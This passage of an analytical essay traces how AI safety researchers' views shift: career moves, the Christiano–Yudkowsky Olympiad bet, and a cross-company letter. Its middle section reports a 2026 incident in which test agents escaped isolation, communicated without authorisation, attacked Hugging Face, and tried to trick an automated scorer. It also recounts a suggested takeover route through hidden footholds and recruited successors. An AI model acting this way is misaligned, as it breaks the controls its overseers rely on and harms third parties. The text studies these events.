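Google may also have had an influence. A company that builds language models has reason to like research with measurable results on such models, and its employees may come to like it too. But the approach isn't confined to Google. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the agenda has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff. It lists among the agenda's outputs a study of hidden objectives by Leike, Hubinger, Chris Olah and many others.

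| Case | What changed first | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2024 | Confidence in his employer | The same programme at another company |
| Christiano, 2021–2024 | His choice of method | Experiments, then theory, then tests of dangerous abilities |
| Turner, 2022–2023 | His view of how training shapes goals | Theorems gave way to experiments before he joined a company |
| MIRI, 2020–2024 | Hope for its own research | Research gave way to policy, with much the same view of the danger |
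| Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025 | Belief that full understanding was achievable | Reverse-engineering gave way to practical tools |

In none of these cases does a new employer or funder clearly come first. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only five cases, all well known, and anyone choosing them knows how they turned out. Even if half of all researchers who move settled on their direction only after arriving, three movers picked at random would all have settled it beforehand one time in eight. Leike, Christiano and Turner would therefore be weak evidence even as a random sample, and they aren't one. People who explain a move in public usually have a considered reason for it, while someone who slowly absorbs the outlook of a new workplace has no occasion to announce it and may not notice.

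The order of events is also known mainly from the researchers' own accounts, and researchers will more readily say that evidence changed their minds than that a salary did.

### The Olympiad bet

A prediction written down in advance is harder to adjust afterwards than an account of one's own career. Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, looked for a near-term event to which they gave different odds. In late 2021 they found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%. Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%, though both thought it unlikely.

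In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a gold-medal-level result on the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's statement that its experimental language model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as human contestants do, without tools or internet access.

Yudkowsky and Christiano worded their predictions slightly differently. Christiano's post quotes Yudkowsky as standing by his figure for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano, in a comment reproduced in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, wanted the bet to depend on an AI built before the contest. The result satisfies Yudkowsky's wording and probably Christiano's.

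How far should this move someone who was unsure which of them to trust? In proportion to the ratio of the two stated probabilities:

odds favouring Yudkowsky after a gold = earlier odds × (16% ÷ 8%) = earlier odds × 2

odds favouring Yudkowsky after no gold = earlier odds × (84% ÷ 92%) ≈ earlier odds × 0.91

An observer who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should move from 50% to 67% in Yudkowsky's favour. One who gave Yudkowsky only a 10% chance of having the better model of AI progress should move to about 18%. If no AI had won gold, the first observer would have moved only from 50% to 48%. It would take about eight such failures to cancel one success, because Christiano risked more by giving the lower probability to an event that then happened.

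Christiano called a doubling "1 bit of epistemic credit". A commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question and that a factor of about 1.05 would be more reasonable, and Christiano largely agreed. Doubling would be right if the two numbers summed up worked-out theories of AI progress, but they were closer to quick guesses. Christiano had also raised his own number after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

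Another commenter reported placing bets that moved a prediction market on the question from 58% down to 40%. By the same arithmetic, anyone who stayed at 40% gained a factor of 2.5 over Yudkowsky and 5 over Christiano. The bet supports Yudkowsky against Christiano, but it supports more strongly than either the people who expected fast progress in mathematics, whatever they thought about alignment. One participant in the discussion complained of having lost track of which models of AI had led to the disagreement.

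Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* raises a different objection, that AI systems had already reached this level before the contest. In May 2025, for instance, Google announced that one of its models had solved a "medium-hard" problem from that year's American olympiad, and the July systems still failed the hardest problem. That is a good reason not to be amazed by the July result, but it doesn't affect the bet, which covers all progress after early 2022, including the progress that made that result unsurprising.

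Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which again doubles the odds. He would raise it by less if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Neither man appears to have announced a change in his general position after the result. Yudkowsky had no reason to change his, and his book with Soares, published two months later, defends views he had held for years.

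Researchers can change their beliefs without changing their work. In the invented example used earlier to compare experiments with theory, a researcher switches to experiments once the probability that powerful AI will come soon and resemble present models passes 44%. A result that doubled the odds would cause only researchers who started between 28% and 44% to switch. Everyone else would revise their estimate but continue the same work. A researcher who keeps the same agenda after a surprising result may therefore still be responding properly to the evidence.

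Christiano wrote that, while searching for a bet, he and Yudkowsky had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but had found no clean disagreement that would resolve before "the end of days". He added that worldviews usually get "modestly undermined" rather than falsified.

### One incident, two reports

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account on August 26. METR and Redwood Research published a joint report on the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood and was on contract to METR. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

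The reports are only partly independent. According to Greenblatt's summary, the investigators took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report in advance, but OpenAI supplied their data and used their findings in its own report. The joint report covers the agents' behaviour and reasoning, almost entirely between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI's report covers a longer period, from May through the company's later response.

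All three organisations accept the following:

- Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and many of them cooperated in the attack.
- An internal research model did most of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI has released, played a smaller part.
- No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face.
- Many agents already had the answers to their test questions, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

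OpenAI and the joint investigators describe the motive differently. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says a primary motive was to cheat by looking up solutions. The joint investigators found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI also says that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood consider the usual press account, in which the agents were after the answers, mistaken.

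The larger difference is over what kind of problem this was. Each of OpenAI's findings suggests something to fix. OpenAI describes four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It connects several of these to training, and says it had not applied its usual safeguards to the evaluation. In later tests, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

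Greenblatt drew a less reassuring lesson, that nobody has a good way to understand or oversee what large groups of AIs are doing. The investigators had to rely on other AIs to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and those AIs were often wrong or overconfident. The investigators did not learn parts of the story they now consider central until their last visit. Greenblatt thinks such incidents are getting harder to understand faster than AIs are getting better at helping.

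These conclusions are compatible. OpenAI's monitor may well have caught these agents, which reasoned in ordinary language and, according to Greenblatt's summary, rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Whether it would catch agents that hid their reasoning is a separate question. Leike and Yudkowsky disagree on the same question about safety tests, which is how likely a dangerous system is to pass them. The joint investigation can't confirm or refute OpenAI's claims about its safeguards, because the parties agreed to exclude that subject.

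*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic and quotes almost none of the models' reasoning in its technical report. The objection is partly fair, but OpenAI's shorter public account does quote that reasoning, and it calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world as well as the company.

Employers probably explain some of the contrast. OpenAI has customers and regulators to reassure, so it gains from a list of repairs. METR had its own interest in motives. The month before the reports came out, it proposed that outside investigators ask what drives such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Earlier opinions matter too. *The OpenAI HuggingFace incident*, the notes to a Redwood podcast, refers to a post titled "Current AIs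 seem pretty misaligned to me", which Greenblatt wrote in April 2026, before the investigation.

Ajeya Cotra's case is more useful because she says what she had expected. She led the technical AI safety programme at what is now Coefficient Giving before she joined METR (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*). In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists five things she had got wrong at the start, including the scale of the cooperation, the agents' aims, and their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help others. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

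So Cotra changed her mind about how far misbehaviour had already gone, but she still expected capabilities to advance extremely fast and interpreted the new facts in that light. Someone who expected slower progress could accept all five corrections and be much less alarmed. In response to questions, she later explained how such an incident could lead to a takeover: agents could keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company and recruit their successors. Her conclusion depends on those steps as well as on the incident.

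### A letter across rival companies

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development if necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher total the next day.

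People at rival companies signed the same text, which would be unlikely if employers determined their staff's opinions. The signatories include Leike, Hubinger and Olah at Anthropic, and Nanda and Rohin Shah at Google, who between them work on several of the agendas compared here.

Employer still made a difference to who signed. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count that compares signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn:

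| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share who signed | Signatures expected at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 232 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 437 |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 426 |

Anthropic employees were about five times as likely to sign the letter as Google employees. We can't tell from these figures whether Anthropic attracts people who already hold such views or leads its employees to adopt them. Its chief executive also signed, which may have made signing easier for other employees. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so signing it is a poor test of whether their employees will disagree with them in public, though 267 signatories chose to stay anonymous. Most employees at every company didn't sign, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the letter's contents.

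Opinions differed widely within OpenAI. Among the signatories there whom Mowshowitz quotes, Vie McCoy opposes stopping and looks forward to a future with many superintelligences. Leo Gao says people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Micah Carroll thinks an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be necessary. At Google, Xerxes Dotiwalla writes that we can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters, which is close to what MIRI says about safety tests.

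The incident seems to have changed some minds, though the letter discusses AI that automates AI research and doesn't mention Hugging Face. McCoy wrote that recent events had shown alignment needs more resources than people had thought. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said afterwards that the industry might have to pace its progress. He hadn't changed employers, but he did have a damaged reputation to repair, so his words are weaker evidence of a change of belief than the pause in training that came with them.

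The letter's wording made agreement easier. Soares went through it clause by clause and found that the phrase "address emerging risks" could mean two things. A reader might take it to mean models that sometimes break out of their enclosures, while some signatories would mean machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks it should be, so that people can sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Without the phrase, the signatories would probably split over which risk worried them.

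Soares also asked what use "security measures" would be against machines that improve themselves. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but the incident and the letter did not change his main position. To him, the agents' escape was an early example of something he had long expected, and better safeguards for such agents would not answer his question.
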